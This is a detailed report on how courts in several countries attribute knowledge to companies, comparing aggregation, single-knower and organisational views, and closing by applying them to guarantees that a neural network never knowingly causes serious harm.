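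In *Southland* (2004), the Fifth Circuit held that courts should look at the state of mind of the officials who made the statement, ordered or approved it, or supplied information or wording for it. Lawyers often summarise this as a rule that the speaker must know, although it is slightly wider. In *Omnicare* (2014), the Sixth Circuit adopted a similar list and added senior managers and directors who ratified, recklessly disregarded or tolerated the statement after it came out. The table applies both rules and full aggregation to Crow's company.

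| Who knows about the side effect | *Southland* | *Omnicare* | Full aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the scientists | No scienter | No scienter | Scienter |
| The finance chief, while the chief executive speaks in good faith | None, unless the finance chief helped with the statement | Scienter, if he let the statement stand | Scienter |
| The chief executive, while public relations staff speak | None, unless he ordered, approved or contributed to the statement | Scienter, since he let the statement stand | Scienter |

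Crow recommends letting a claim proceed when an officer or director clearly knew the truth, even if somebody else spoke. That is close to the rule the Sixth Circuit adopted four years later. It seems better than *Southland*, which gives an executive with bad news a reason to leave public statements to people who have not heard it. It also does not require aggregation, because whenever *Omnicare* makes the company liable in these examples, one senior person knows both that the drug is dangerous and that the company has told the public otherwise. The scientists, however, may not have known that the chief executive was going to say anything.

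The Second Circuit considered people in the scientists' position in *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020). Investors alleged that employees of a surgical gown company knew its gowns had failed tests while the company told the public how well the gowns protected people. The court upheld the dismissal of the claim because the investors had not connected those employees with the statements. An employee may know that a product is faulty without knowing what the company says about it.

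Two decisions from 2008 allow investors to proceed without naming anyone who knew, which can look like support for aggregation. In *Dynex*, the Second Circuit held that investors may raise a strong inference of scienter against a company without raising one against any particular individual, but they must still show that someone whose state of mind counts as the company's probably had scienter. In *Tellabs*, Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit gave the example of General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. An outsider could not say who had approved the announcement, but it must have been someone senior enough to know that it was false.

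The difference from aggregation is clearer in symbols. Let p be the fact that the company sold no SUVs and q the fact that it is announcing a million sales. Write K(a, p) for "a knows p". Posner's example supports the conclusion that there is some person a for whom

K(a, p) and K(a, q).

Aggregation requires only that there be some person a and some person b, who may be different people, for whom

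K(a, p) and K(b, q).

Each fact can be known to somebody without any one person knowing both. In Posner's example, there is a guilty person whose name the investors do not yet know, but in a case that depends on aggregation, there may be no such person.

Posner also described how a company can make a false statement without any such person. A junior employee makes a mistake, it passes up the hierarchy, and an executive who was at worst careless repeats it in public. This explanation becomes harder to believe as the falsehood gets larger and closer to the centre of the business. Tellabs had allegedly misled investors about its most important products, and the judges let the claim proceed. The investors in Dynex did not have to name anyone, but they had not set out enough facts to support the inference.

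The dead patient's family could use the same kind of argument if the clinic printed each patient's drugs on the front of the chart and every box of Y carried a warning about X. The nurse who gave him Y would almost certainly have seen both, and the family could offer this as circumstantial evidence of what one person knew. They can't do this on the original facts, because everyone accepts that no employee had seen both pieces of information.

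### Whether the precedents needed aggregation

Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein attacked the doctrine's history in *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997) and called the broadest reading of the doctrine "a frightening bedtime story". According to the summary in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, they argued that *Bank of New England* and the cases before it had implicitly required wilful blindness. A person is wilfully blind when they suspect a fact and deliberately avoid confirming it, which the law often treats as knowledge. On Hagemann and Grinstein's reading, courts had never convicted a company merely by adding together what innocent employees knew.

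Much of the evidence against the bank supports this view. The First Circuit wrote that the head tellers, Murphy and Orlandella, knew both how McDonough made his withdrawals and that the bank required its staff to report large cash transactions. A bank auditor had discussed with both of them the duty to report several transactions that added up to more than $10,000 in a day. After an internal investigation, somebody at the bank wrote that whoever managed the branch must have known "something strange was going on". If this evidence was accurate, prosecutors did not have to combine what different employees knew to show that the bank knew. The two women's acquittal leaves some doubt about what they intended, but little doubt that they had been told about the reporting duty.

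The trial judge's instructions are less favourable to the theory. She told jurors separately that they could infer knowledge if a defendant had consciously avoided learning about the reporting rules. Wilful blindness was therefore an additional way to prove that the bank knew, and jurors could add up what employees knew without finding it. The appeal judges approved this and also wrote that it was irrelevant whether employees handling one part of an operation knew what those handling another part were doing.

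Conscious avoidance did matter to wilfulness, because the judge's test of organisational indifference was whether the bank had "consciously avoided learning about and observing" its duties. Hagemann and Grinstein are therefore right that the jury could not properly have convicted the bank for an innocent failure to connect facts. But the judges did endorse aggregation as a way to prove knowledge, and Hagemann and Grinstein are wrong if they mean to deny this.

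The trucking cases are also mixed. Sawyer's officials had decided that checking the logs would cost too much, which is fairly close to wilful blindness. But the judges in Inland Freight did not ask whether anybody had avoided the truth. Wilful blindness may be a good limit on the doctrine, but it does not describe all of these decisions.

Elliott objects that the theory contradicts itself when a court applies it to a company as a whole, because if the employees' knowledge is the company's, the company already knows what it is supposedly avoiding. Diamantis's distinction between pieces and conclusions removes most of this difficulty. A company can have all the pieces and still avoid the conclusion, just as a person can keep two bank statements in a drawer and refuse to add them up.

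The two writers also disagree about how widely courts accept the doctrine. Elliott writes that most federal circuits have adopted it, while Diamantis writes that few courts have. They probably differ because judges often repeat the general rule but rarely decide a case based on it. Nyquist and colleagues find that courts have become sceptical of aggregation whenever it would directly decide whether a company was liable.

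### England and Canada

English courts rejected aggregation more completely, and the consequences became clear after the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in March 1987, killing 193 people. The ferry had left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the officer responsible for checking them had left without seeing them shut. The captain had no warning light on the bridge, and managers on shore had dismissed captains' requests for one.

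Relatives of the dead wanted the inquest to consider whether these failures together made the company guilty of manslaughter. Lord Justice Bingham rejected the argument later that year. He held that evidence against one person could not strengthen the case against another, and that this applied to companies too. Prosecutors nevertheless charged the ferry company, P&O European Ferries, and the case came to trial in 1990. Mr Justice Turner accepted that a company could commit manslaughter, but he would not combine the faults of different people. He directed the jury to acquit P&O because prosecutors had not shown that any one person who directed the company was guilty.

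In 1997 a Great Western train passed a red signal at Southall, in west London, and hit a freight train. Seven people died. Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter by gross negligence and argued that they did not need to find a guilty mind in a director, because the offence required no particular state of mind. In Attorney General's Reference (No 2 of 1999), the Court of Appeal agreed that the offence required none, but held that a company could be convicted only through the guilt of an identified human being.

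That decision is hard to defend with Tatel's argument. He feared that aggregation would turn negligence into knowledge, but the train company was accused only of negligence. If several employees each make a small mistake, it is natural to say that together they ran the railway with gross carelessness. The English judges refused to add the mistakes together because of their rule about whose faults count as the company's, which is a separate question from whether innocent knowledge can add up to guilty knowledge.

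Parliament replaced this rule in cases of death with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. Prosecutors must now prove that the way a company managed or organised its activities caused a death and was a gross breach of its duty of care, and that senior management's part in this was a substantial element of the breach. They no longer have to find one guilty person. A jury could convict the clinic under this Act if its record-keeping was bad enough, without deciding whether the clinic knew Y would kill the patient.

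The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 still requires one guilty person but widens the group of people who qualify. A company now commits an economic crime, such as fraud or bribery, if a senior manager commits it while acting within his actual or apparent authority. Senior managers include people with a significant role in running a substantial part of the business, even if they are not directors. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, included a clause to extend this rule to every criminal offence. The clause would not allow courts to combine different people's knowledge, because one senior manager must have committed the whole offence.

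Canada's Parliament distinguished negligence from knowledge more directly. It rewrote the rules for organisations after an explosion at the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia killed 26 miners in 1992. For offences of negligence, section 22.1 of the Criminal Code allows a court to combine the conduct of two or more representatives, including ordinary employees, and ask whether one person who had done all of it would have been guilty. The prosecution must also show that the responsible senior officer, or the senior officers collectively, fell markedly short of the care that could reasonably be expected to prevent the offence.

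The Canadian Department of Justice's guide to the reform gives the example of a factory with three safety systems. If one worker turned off all three and people died, he would probably face a charge of criminal negligence. If three workers each turned off one, believing that the other two were still running, perhaps none of them would be guilty, but the factory could be, because it had turned off all three through its workers.

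Section 22.2 covers offences that require a more serious kind of fault, such as knowledge or intent, and it has no equivalent provision for combining people. To convict the organisation, a court must find that "one of its senior officers" meant at least partly to benefit it. That officer must also have committed the offence, directed other people to carry out the act while having the necessary state of mind, or known that a representative was committing the offence and failed to take all reasonable steps to stop it. The person who acts and the person who knows can be different, but a court cannot combine what several people knew to establish the officer's knowledge.

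In Canada, therefore, a court could combine what the receptionist and the pharmacist did, and convict the clinic of criminal negligence if those in charge had also fallen far enough below the expected standard of care. But it could not convict the clinic of murder by combining what the two employees knew. The objection about negligence supports this result, which shows that a legal system can refuse to combine knowledge and still hold some badly organised companies liable.

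### The Justice Department's change of policy

American prosecutors have recently moved towards the one-person view in their policy, though the statutes have not changed. Galeotti's speech of June 2025 accompanied new Justice Department guidelines on foreign bribery. Nyquist and colleagues quote the instruction that prosecutors should "not attribute nonspecific malfeasance to corporate structures". In December Galeotti accepted that there could be exceptions, but he singled out diffuse knowledge within a company as something the department did not want to prosecute.

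The officials did not clearly distinguish combining knowledge from combining intent. Nyquist and colleagues think the department may mainly be giving up collective intent, which most courts had already rejected. If so, the policy will probably change settlement talks more than trials. Prosecutors could still argue that a company's own policies showed a guilty state of mind, or look harder for one employee who knew. A later administration could reverse the department's policy while there is still time to prosecute conduct from this period.

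State prosecutors do not have to follow it. A Massachusetts appeals court explained in 2011 that collective knowledge is appropriate when an offence requires only knowledge, but not when it requires intent or recklessness. In 2022 the court relied on what a company's employees collectively knew to find probable cause that the company had knowingly broken a law against labour trafficking.

Under the Massachusetts rule, prosecutors can add up knowledge but not recklessness, which seems odd because recklessness is less serious. One possible explanation is that recklessness requires somebody to be conscious of a risk, while knowledge is information that a company can hold in several places at once. But the *Model Penal Code*'s definition of knowledge also requires awareness, so opponents of aggregation can reasonably ask who in the clinic was aware that the patient would die.

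## The view that knowledge depends on how the organisation handles information

Lawyers who take the third view accept that nobody at the clinic was aware that Y would kill the patient, but they ask why. They treat facts split across the company as the company's knowledge if somebody kept them apart on purpose, if the company had a duty to bring them together, or if it had built a system to act on them. A court would therefore need to find out what was supposed to happen to the receptionist's form after the patient handed it over.

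### Keeping employees apart on purpose

Diamantis (2019), in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, imagines a gas company, based on PG&E, whose pipeline explodes and kills several people. The office staff knew the safety standards and the field staff knew how the company was running the pipeline, but no working channel connected them. A technical fault that nobody could have known about might have blocked the channel. Executives might have seen the need for a channel and decided that it cost too much. Or the two departments might once have talked freely, until an executive who feared prosecution stopped them.

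Under the last explanation, the company's conduct seems about as bad as knowingly breaking the standards. But in every version, the company escapes that charge under respondeat superior, because no employee knew both facts.

Diamantis thinks the doctrine of wilful blindness probably would not cover the executive who separates the two departments, because courts apply it to one person at a time. In Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court required a defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The executive is keeping other people ignorant, and she may have no particular suspicion about the pipeline herself.

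The False Claims Act gives plaintiffs more options. The D.C. Circuit ruled against Science Applications' accusers, but its decision still lets plaintiffs argue that a company's structure kept it deliberately or recklessly ignorant. The National Law Review reports that Science Applications had a computerised system for finding conflicts of interest, but the system left out some of the company's business relationships, the descriptions of the company's work were incomplete, and the keywords did not match those descriptions well. The article predicted that lawyers would argue less about who knew which facts and more about why nobody had put the facts together.

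It also warned that lawyers would argue with hindsight. After something has gone wrong, almost any missed connection looks like a defect in a database or in the list of people invited to a meeting. If a plaintiff could win by showing only the defect, recklessness would mean little more than negligence. Evidence that managers chose the arrangement, or kept it after being warned, would make a much stronger case.

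### Elliott's test of the company's controls

In *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, Elliott objects that a company cannot avoid learning what it already knows. This objection is much weaker once courts distinguish the separate facts a company holds from the conclusion they support. On a practical level, Elliott also complains that when no individual was wilfully blind, a judge deciding whether the company as a whole was can only guess from evidence about its culture or let the company off.

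Elliott thinks judges will face this choice more often, because some businesses are organised in a way that leads them to commit fraud without any of their staff agreeing to it. His example is the banks before the 2008 financial crisis, whose executives set unrealistic profit targets and spent too little on legal and compliance departments.

Elliott takes his alternative from management cybernetics, the study of how large organisations regulate themselves, which the British academic Stafford Beer founded. In Beer's model, a company's operations deal with the outside world, and a regulatory function takes in information about the operations and responds to it. No regulator can use all the available information. A thermostat reduces every temperature to "too hot" or "too cold" and discards the rest, which works because the rest doesn't matter for heating a room. Elliott asks whether a company's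 regulatory function could take in the information that the law required it to use. If managers had built it so that it could not, he would let jurors combine what the employees knew to show that the company had the information it needed to comply.

A reporting law more or less lists the information a company needs, but fraud statutes do not. Elliott would therefore have courts look at the best practice of similar firms, how often the same kind of crime got past the company's controls, and how easily the company could have changed those controls.

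Elliott tests the idea on a tax preparation firm. One employee files a false return without knowing it is false, while the colleague who does know is off sick. Under full aggregation, the firm knew the return was false. Elliott would excuse the firm if it could show that the failure was inconsistent with its policies and with how its staff usually carried them out. Without the second condition, any company could protect itself by writing good policies, even if its staff usually ignored them.

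Elliott writes that the Bank of New England's rules produced a report only when a single transaction exceeded $10,000, so its controls could not detect what McDonough was doing. That does not fit the trial evidence, since a memo and the branch manual both dealt with adding a customer's transactions together. But the bank would still fail Elliott's test, because its staff broke the written policy by letting 31 withdrawals through without a report.

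Elliott argues that legislators wrote criminal statutes for human beings, and that the purpose of prosecuting companies is to make them prevent their own crimes. He does not claim that his test finds a state of mind like a person's. That purpose is reasonable, but the statutes still use the word "knowingly", and if nobody at a company ever considered whether its controls were good enough, most lawyers would call it negligent. His test is easier to defend when a law tells companies what information to gather, as the bank reporting law did, than when prosecutors allege fraud.

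### Germany's duty to organise knowledge

German courts apply a general version of such a duty in contract disputes. For example, a seller that deliberately hides a defect loses protections that the contract would otherwise give it, so when a company sells a building, judges have to decide what the company knew about the building. The Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest civil court, set out its approach most fully on 2 February 1996. An organisation must store information that its staff can see is likely to matter later, and pass it on to the colleagues who will need it. Those colleagues must look it up when they have a reason to. If an organisation neglects these duties, a court treats it as knowing what it would have known if it had fulfilled them.

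The judges wanted people who deal with an organisation to be neither worse nor better off than people who deal with one individual. An individual seller would have remembered the damp in the cellar, and a company should not benefit from filing the surveyor's letter in another department. Linke (2021), who examines how these rules apply when companies use autonomous systems, calls this a duty to organise knowledge.

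The duty is more limited than simple aggregation because judges consider how important a fact looked when the employee learned it, rather than how important it turned out to be. This removes part of the hindsight problem that the Ford Pinto case raises for full aggregation.

The BGH does not allow this approach when a claimant alleges something worse than a breach of contract. Its *Sittenwidrige Schädigung bei der Beteiligung an einer Fondsgesellschaft* (2016) concerned a property fund that planned to build flats on part of an old gasworks in Berlin. The city had listed the whole site as possibly contaminated since 1989. On 8 November 1994 the district office gave the fund's promoter permission to demolish the old buildings, but ordered it to test for toxic hydrocarbons because surveyors had found high levels nearby. Four weeks later the promoter issued a prospectus that did not mention contamination,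 and investors joined before the end of the year. The fund would have to pay for any clean-up, and builders found contaminated soil in 1995.

The investors sued under section 826 of the Civil Code, which covers intentional harm that offends common decency. The lower appeal court added together the contents of the files and what unnamed employees and the board knew, and held that the promoter had the necessary intent. It did not decide whether the board had known about the suspicion.

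The BGH agreed that the prospectus should have mentioned the suspicion, but it overturned the judgment. Section 826 requires moral condemnation, unlike a contract claim for deliberately hiding a defect. The judges held that a court cannot construct a conscious deception by fitting together what different employees knew "like a mosaic". They added that the human being who intends the harm must generally also have the matching knowledge. The BGH sent the case back to the lower court, where the investors could still try to prove that a senior representative had known.

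The BGH's *Urteil vom 8. März 2021* (2021), which arose from a carmaker's use of illegal software to cheat emissions tests, extended this to groups of companies. If a claimant cannot piece together the knowledge of employees within one company, he has even less basis for doing so across several. Schellenberg (2023), in *Neue Lösungsansätze zur Wissenszurechnung im Konzern vor dem Hintergrund moderner Informationssysteme*, asks whether the courts missed a chance in the diesel cases, and considers treating a corporate group as a single system, given how modern information systems work. The question is fair, because a parent company and its subsidiary may share a database more easily than two departments of one firm once shared paper files. But quick access to a file does not show that anyone meant to deceive a buyer, which is what section 826 is about.

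### Corporate culture and systems in Australia

Australia's federal Criminal Code allows a court to attribute guilty knowledge to a company based on how the company works. A company has the knowledge that an offence requires if it authorised or permitted the offence, even tacitly. Prosecutors can prove this through its board or a senior manager, or by showing that its "corporate culture" encouraged or tolerated breaking the law, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. The Code defines corporate culture as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice, either in the whole company or in the part where the offence took place.

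Elliott considers this kind of evidence too vague. Prosecutors have rarely relied on these provisions, so it is unclear how much they would have to prove. The Code is simpler for offences of negligence, where, like Canada's, it lets a court combine the conduct of any number of employees.

Australian judges have developed the civil law case by case. In Krakowski v Eurolynx Properties (1995), a company sold a shop with a tenant. The lease made the rent look better than it was, because a side agreement that the buyers never saw gave the tenant money and a rent-free period. Australia's highest court, the High Court, found the seller liable for fraud. It held that a company could not escape responsibility by dividing a transaction among its officers.

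Some lawyers took this as general support for aggregation, but the Full Federal Court read it more narrowly in Commonwealth Bank v Kojic (2016). The trial judge had combined what two bank officers knew and found that the bank had treated its customers unconscionably, although neither officer had acted unconscionably alone. The appeal judges reversed that finding. They left open whether the result might differ where employees have a duty to share what they know, which is close to the German rule for contracts.

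In Productivity Partners v ACCC (2024), the judges could see from a change in a college's procedures that it was prepared to profit from a risk it understood, so they did not need to add up its employees' knowledge. The college enrolled students who paid their fees with government loans, and some recruiting agents were signing up people who did not want a course or could not manage one. As safeguards, the college telephoned new students to check on them and, before they owed any money, withdrew those who had not engaged with the course. In 2015 it dropped both safeguards, and enrolments rose. The High Court unanimously upheld the finding that the college had acted unconscionably.

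Members of the court drew on the work of Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia. She argues that a company's systems, policies and practices show its state of mind, a theory she calls systems intentionality. A system coordinates steps towards some end, so an observer can often infer the end from the steps without finding a person who had it in mind. Suppose a bank's software charges customers for annual advice and has no step for checking whether they received it. If the bank runs the software for years, a court could infer that the bank intends to charge customers whether or not they receive advice.

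Inferring knowledge from a system is harder when the system is simply bad. A missing step may be deliberate, or the designer may have forgotten it. The college's case was fairly clear because it had removed existing safeguards. The bank's case would be clearer if customers had complained and the managers had left the software unchanged.

### Diamantis's test of effort and obviousness

Diamantis bases his own proposal on the difference between holding separate facts, which he calls information, and having drawn the conclusion that follows from them, which he calls knowledge. He thinks courts treat either none or potentially all of a company's dispersed information as knowledge.

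He calls his account functional because the line between the two can shift with the company and the kind of information. He also argues that criminal law uses knowledge mainly to grade blame, so an equally blameworthy internal state can substitute for knowledge, as wilful blindness already does. This lets him avoid deciding whether companies really have minds.

An audit of its employees' work can help a company run more efficiently and prevent crimes, but it can also give an employee the knowledge that prosecutors need. Diamantis argues that respondeat superior makes ignorance safer, because a company is liable only if one person has all the relevant knowledge. Collective knowledge reverses the incentive. A company that is treated as knowing everything its employees know has to collect and process all of that information, at a cost that may eventually exceed the harm it prevents.

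As an invented example, suppose a knowing offence carries a fine of $1 million, and the clinic has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing a patient with a bad combination of drugs. Sending the forms to the pharmacist would reduce that chance to 1 in 1,000. But if a patient died anyway, prosecutors would have a 30% chance of finding one employee who had seen both facts, compared with no chance if the forms were not sent.

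| Rule | Expected yearly fine without the link | Expected yearly fine with the link |
|---|---|---|
| Respondeat superior | $0 | 0.001 × 0.3 × $1 million = $300 |
| Collective knowledge, with certain conviction | 0.01 × $1 million = $10,000 | 0.001 × $1 million = $1,000 |

The link prevents nine deaths in ten, yet under respondeat superior it raises the clinic's expected fine. Under the collective knowledge doctrine it saves the clinic $9,000 a year. The first result is perverse, but saving $300 is a weak reason to endanger patients, and a clinic without the link would still face negligence lawsuits. The danger of overspending also depends on the size of the fine. If fines matched the harm, a clinic would stop spending once another dollar on compliance prevented less than a dollar of harm. Diamantis's worry is more serious where the penalty for a knowing crime is much larger than the harm.

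Diamantis found no test suited to large companies in philosophers' work on group knowledge. Jennifer Lackey holds that a group knows something only if a significant percentage of its members do, which is even stricter than respondeat superior. Frederick Schmitt allows a group to know something that none of its members knows, provided all of them would accept the reason for believing it. Diamantis points out that under this test a company could avoid knowing anything technical by hiring one untrained summer intern.

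His own rule is that a company knows whatever any employee knows within the scope of their work, along with any conclusion that is not too distant from those facts. He measures distance by effort and obviousness. Effort is what it would take for this company to design and run an information system that let some employee draw the conclusion. Obviousness is the proportion of similar companies whose systems would allow them to draw it. A court should attribute a conclusion to the company more readily when reaching it takes little effort and most similar companies would have reached it.

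Put like this, the test looks like negligence, which also concerns what a reasonable company would have done. Diamantis replies that his test is stricter. Negligence may require only that most companies would have drawn the conclusion with modest effort, whereas he requires that a large majority would have drawn it with very little effort. This brings the test closer to actual knowledge, but the employees of a company that very carelessly misses something easy and obvious may still have been unaware of the danger. He therefore has to persuade courts that such carelessness is as bad as awareness.

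The test also depends heavily on what other companies do. If no clinic compares forms with prescriptions, the conclusion is not obvious for any of them, and a whole industry can stay ignorant. Diamantis answers that regulators can change industry practice, and that the effort required will fall as compliance software gets cheaper. He admits that his test would cost more to apply than the present rules, since each side would probably call expert witnesses, and that companies would find its results harder to predict. Unpredictability matters more in a criminal trial than in a dispute over money, because people should be able to tell in advance what counts as a crime.

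### Measuring how quickly a company can find a fact

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to quantify what a company knows. He starts from the philosophical theory of extended cognition, which holds that a notebook or a phone can be part of a person's mind if the person relies on it in the right way. Some legal scholars have applied the theory to companies, whose servers and databases would then be part of the corporate mind. Perrier proposes that a company's knowledge of a fact depends on how quickly and reliably the company can retrieve it.

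For each search that the company could run, he calculates a score

s = (1 − e) / (1 + T/T₀)

where T is the time or other cost that the search is expected to take, T₀ is a reference time that suits the context, and e is the chance of an error. The error combines the chance r that the search misses the fact, the chance g that an AI system misstates what it found, and the chance v that the final check goes wrong:

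e = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − g)(1 − v).

This assumes the three errors are independent. The company's score for the fact is the score of its best available search. The company counts as knowing the fact if that score reaches a threshold, which depends on the legal standard.

Suppose the clinic's computer can compare a patient's form with a list of dangerous combinations in 2 seconds. It misses 5% of these combinations, the final check fails 2% of the time, and no AI system writes the answer, so g is zero. Then 1 − e is 0.95 × 0.98, or 0.931. With a reference time of 10 seconds, the score is 0.931 / 1.2, or about 0.78, which is above a threshold of 0.7.

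If somebody has to fetch the form from a filing room, which takes ten minutes, the score falls to about 0.015. But ten minutes is not long when a patient's life is at stake. With a reference time of an hour, the same delay scores about 0.80, and the clinic passes again. The outcome therefore depends on the reference time, and the formula gives a court no way to choose it.

Perrier's simulation has the same difficulty. He invented two companies and gave them the same 62 documents. The first searched by keyword, while the second searched by meaning and had a language model check the results. On one task, both found the right answer without error. The first took 5.90 seconds and scored 0.63, and the second took 2.06 seconds and scored 0.83. With a threshold of 0.7, only the second company counted as knowing the fact. The times were simulated, and Perrier calls the experiment a toy, but a judge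 seems unlikely to convict one company and acquit the other because of a difference of about four seconds.

The failed searches are more persuasive. Some incriminating documents used euphemisms such as "market harmony" for price fixing, and the keyword search missed the ones needed for two of the four tasks. A company has a weak excuse for its ignorance if it relies on such a search when a better one is easy to get.

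Perrier treats a high score as actual knowledge only if the company ran the search. If it could have run a good search and did not, it has constructive knowledge, meaning that the law treats it as knowing what it should have found out. Wilful blindness requires a deliberate choice not to run a search that takes almost no resources and is almost certain to work. In his example, a regulator warns a financial firm about certain suspicious payments. A query would find them in seconds, but a manager tells the compliance team to run no new searches until the next audit.

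He is less clear about which searches count as available. His definition covers what a company's existing systems can do, so a company that buys better software becomes liable for knowing more. But he also describes a bank that has constructive knowledge of money laundering because it could have built a better detector but chose to save the money. Courts would need the second version, because otherwise companies could keep their scores low by keeping their old software.

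### Three versions of the clinic

The original story leaves open why the receptionist's form never reached the pharmacist. In one version, the forms go into a drawer and nobody has ever thought of sending them on, although most clinics send theirs and it would cost little. In another, the clinic used to send them, until a manager who feared prosecution stopped it so that the staff would learn less. In the third, the clinic checks every prescription against the patient's form, but a freak computer fault loses this patient's form. The table shows whether the clinic knew that Y would kill the patient, or had a legal equivalent of knowledge.

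| Test | Nobody thought of it | A manager stopped it | A freak fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate separation | No | Yes | No |
| Elliott's adequate controls | Yes | Yes | No |
| German duty to organise knowledge | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| German rule on immoral harm | No | Only if one senior person knew of the danger | No |
| Australian corporate culture | Possibly | Probably | No |
| Diamantis's effort and obviousness | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
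| Perrier's speed and reliability | Constructive knowledge, if the reference time is long enough | Wilful blindness | Constructive knowledge |

Nearly all the tests count against the clinic when a manager stopped the forms. The BGH's rule on immoral harm is the exception, because a manager who wants the staff to know less may not know of any danger to this patient.

They disagree more about the forms in the drawer. Nobody at the clinic decided to keep the information separate, so a court that requires deliberate separation would call the clinic negligent at most. Elliott and Diamantis would both count the facts as known, mainly because other clinics put them together. Bant's theory could support either conclusion. A clinic presumably asks patients about their drugs to prevent dangerous combinations, so leaving the forms in a drawer might be a mistake in a system meant to protect patients.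 But if the clinic collects the forms only to satisfy inspectors, a court could infer that it does not care what is in them.

The freak fault is harder to judge under the tests that use measurements. Under Diamantis's test, a court could ask what it costs to detect that a patient's drugs interact. This costs very little and most clinics do it, so the clinic knew. Or the court could ask what it would have cost to detect this interaction despite the fault. That would have taken a second, independent system, which few clinics have, so the clinic did not know. His definitions do not settle which question the court should ask.

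Perrier's score has a similar problem because it is an average. A search that works 98% of the time gives the clinic a high score for every patient, including the 2% whom it fails. By his definition, the clinic could have known about the danger to this patient, even though it ran the search and got the wrong answer. Elliott's approach seems better here because the clinic could show that the failure was inconsistent with both its policy and its usual practice.

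## What each view would require of a guarantee about a neural network

A court decides what a clinic knew after a patient has died, but a developer who promises that an AI system will never knowingly do serious harm must decide in advance what counts as knowing. Under every legal view, the developer can promise that the system never takes an action when it knows that the action is seriously harmful, but the meaning of "knows" depends on the view.

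The three guarantees in the table are original to this report. They apply the legal views to neural networks, although the judges and lawyers behind those views were writing about people in companies. What a system "stores" includes its weights and its activations for the text it is processing.

| Guarantee | The system knows that an action is seriously harmful if |
|---|---|
| Sum | this follows from everything the system stores |
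| Single knower | one component represents it |
| Organisation | this information reaches the computation that selects the action, or the developer designed the system so that it would |

### Distributed knowledge

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives a precise version of the sum for networks of processors that each have their own memory and learn about one another only through messages. A processor's view is the information it has at a given moment. A processor knows a claim if the claim is true in every situation in which the processor would have the same view. A group has distributed knowledge of a claim if the claim is true in every situation that no member can rule out.

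The clinic has four situations to consider, and the first row of this table is the true one.

| Situation | Can the receptionist rule it out? | Can the pharmacist rule it out? | Would Y kill the patient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He takes X, and X with Y is fatal | No | No | Yes |
| He takes X, and X with Y is safe | No | Yes | No |
| He does not take X, and X with Y is fatal | Yes | No | No |
| He does not take X, and X with Y is safe | Yes | Yes | No |

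The receptionist and the pharmacist are each left with two possible situations, and Y kills the patient in only one of the two, so neither knows that it would kill him. But only the first situation, in which Y kills him, is consistent with what both of them know, so together they have distributed knowledge that it would. *Reasoning About Knowledge*, a textbook by Halpern, Moses, Ronald Fagin and Moshe Vardi, describes distributed knowledge as what a "wise man" would know if he knew everything that each member of the group knows.

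Halpern and Moses write D for distributed knowledge and S for "someone in the group knows". Let p be the fact that the patient takes X and q the fact that X with Y is fatal. At the clinic, S(p), S(q) and D(p and q) are true, but S(p and q) is false. *Revisiting Epistemic Logic with Names* (2021) draws the same contrast for groups of agents who share a name. If one subgroup has distributed knowledge of p and another of q, the two together have distributed knowledge of both, but if someone in one subgroup knows p and someone in the other knows q, it does not follow that anyone knows both.

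Anything that someone in a group knows is also distributed knowledge, but distributed knowledge is often something that no one in the group knows. Halpern and Moses call the step from distributed knowledge to somebody's knowledge "fact discovery". Their example is a deadlock, in which several programs are stuck because each is waiting for another. Each program may have information about only part of the circle, so a detection algorithm has to discover the whole. The clinic had no equivalent procedure for combining the form and the pharmacology.

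S and D are equivalent if all the processors share one memory and their knowledge depends only on its contents. A transformer partly meets this condition, because its layers share the residual stream. But each layer also has its own weights, and later layers can use a fact in those weights only if that layer writes it to the stream.

### How much one fact reveals

Distributed knowledge is all or nothing, so it does not measure how close each part came to the answer. Suppose the clinic's two facts are independent and each has a 50% chance of being true. Before anyone checks, the chance that Y would kill the patient is 25%. Someone who learns only that the patient takes X, or only that the combination is fatal, should raise this to 50%, and someone who learns both is certain.

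A nurse who knowingly took a 50% risk of killing a patient would be reckless, but she would not have the practical certainty that knowledge requires. A guarantee that only rules out knowingly causing harm would therefore let a system act when it saw a 50% risk of harm. A developer could rule this out by promising that the system will never act when it seriously suspects harm.

Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no question where "yes" has probability p, the uncertainty is

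H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

An even chance has 1 bit of uncertainty, a one-in-four chance has 0.811, and a certainty has none. If one of the two facts is false, Y is safe and no uncertainty remains. If it is true, the chance of death is even and 1 bit remains. On average half a bit remains, so each fact provides 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits about the harm. The two facts separately provide about 0.62 bits, and only someone who combines them gets the other 0.19.

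That average does not show what happens to the patient in danger. When the receptionist learns that he takes X, her uncertainty rises from 0.811 bits to 1 bit. All the useful information in her form comes from patients who do not take X, and Y would not have harmed them anyway.

Each part can carry no information about the harm on its own. Suppose some batches of Y contain an additive that neutralises X but poisons anyone who is not taking X. Y now kills patients who take X if the additive is missing, and patients who don't take X if it is present, so it kills when exactly one of the two facts is true. If half the patients take X and half the batches contain the additive, the chance of death is 50%, and learning only one of the facts doesn't change it. Each fact alone carries 0 bits about the harm, but the pair carries 1 bit, which is enough to determine whether the patient dies. If two components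 of a network each held one of these facts, a researcher could study either component alone for years without finding any sign of danger.

These figures describe what an outside observer could infer from a component if the observer already knew the pharmacology and how common each fact was. They do not imply that the component, or anything connected to it, makes the inference.

### Why the sum guarantee comes close to strict liability

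The sum guarantee inherits a property called closure under deduction, which means that anyone who knows some facts also knows whatever follows from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* writes the principle as

K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ).

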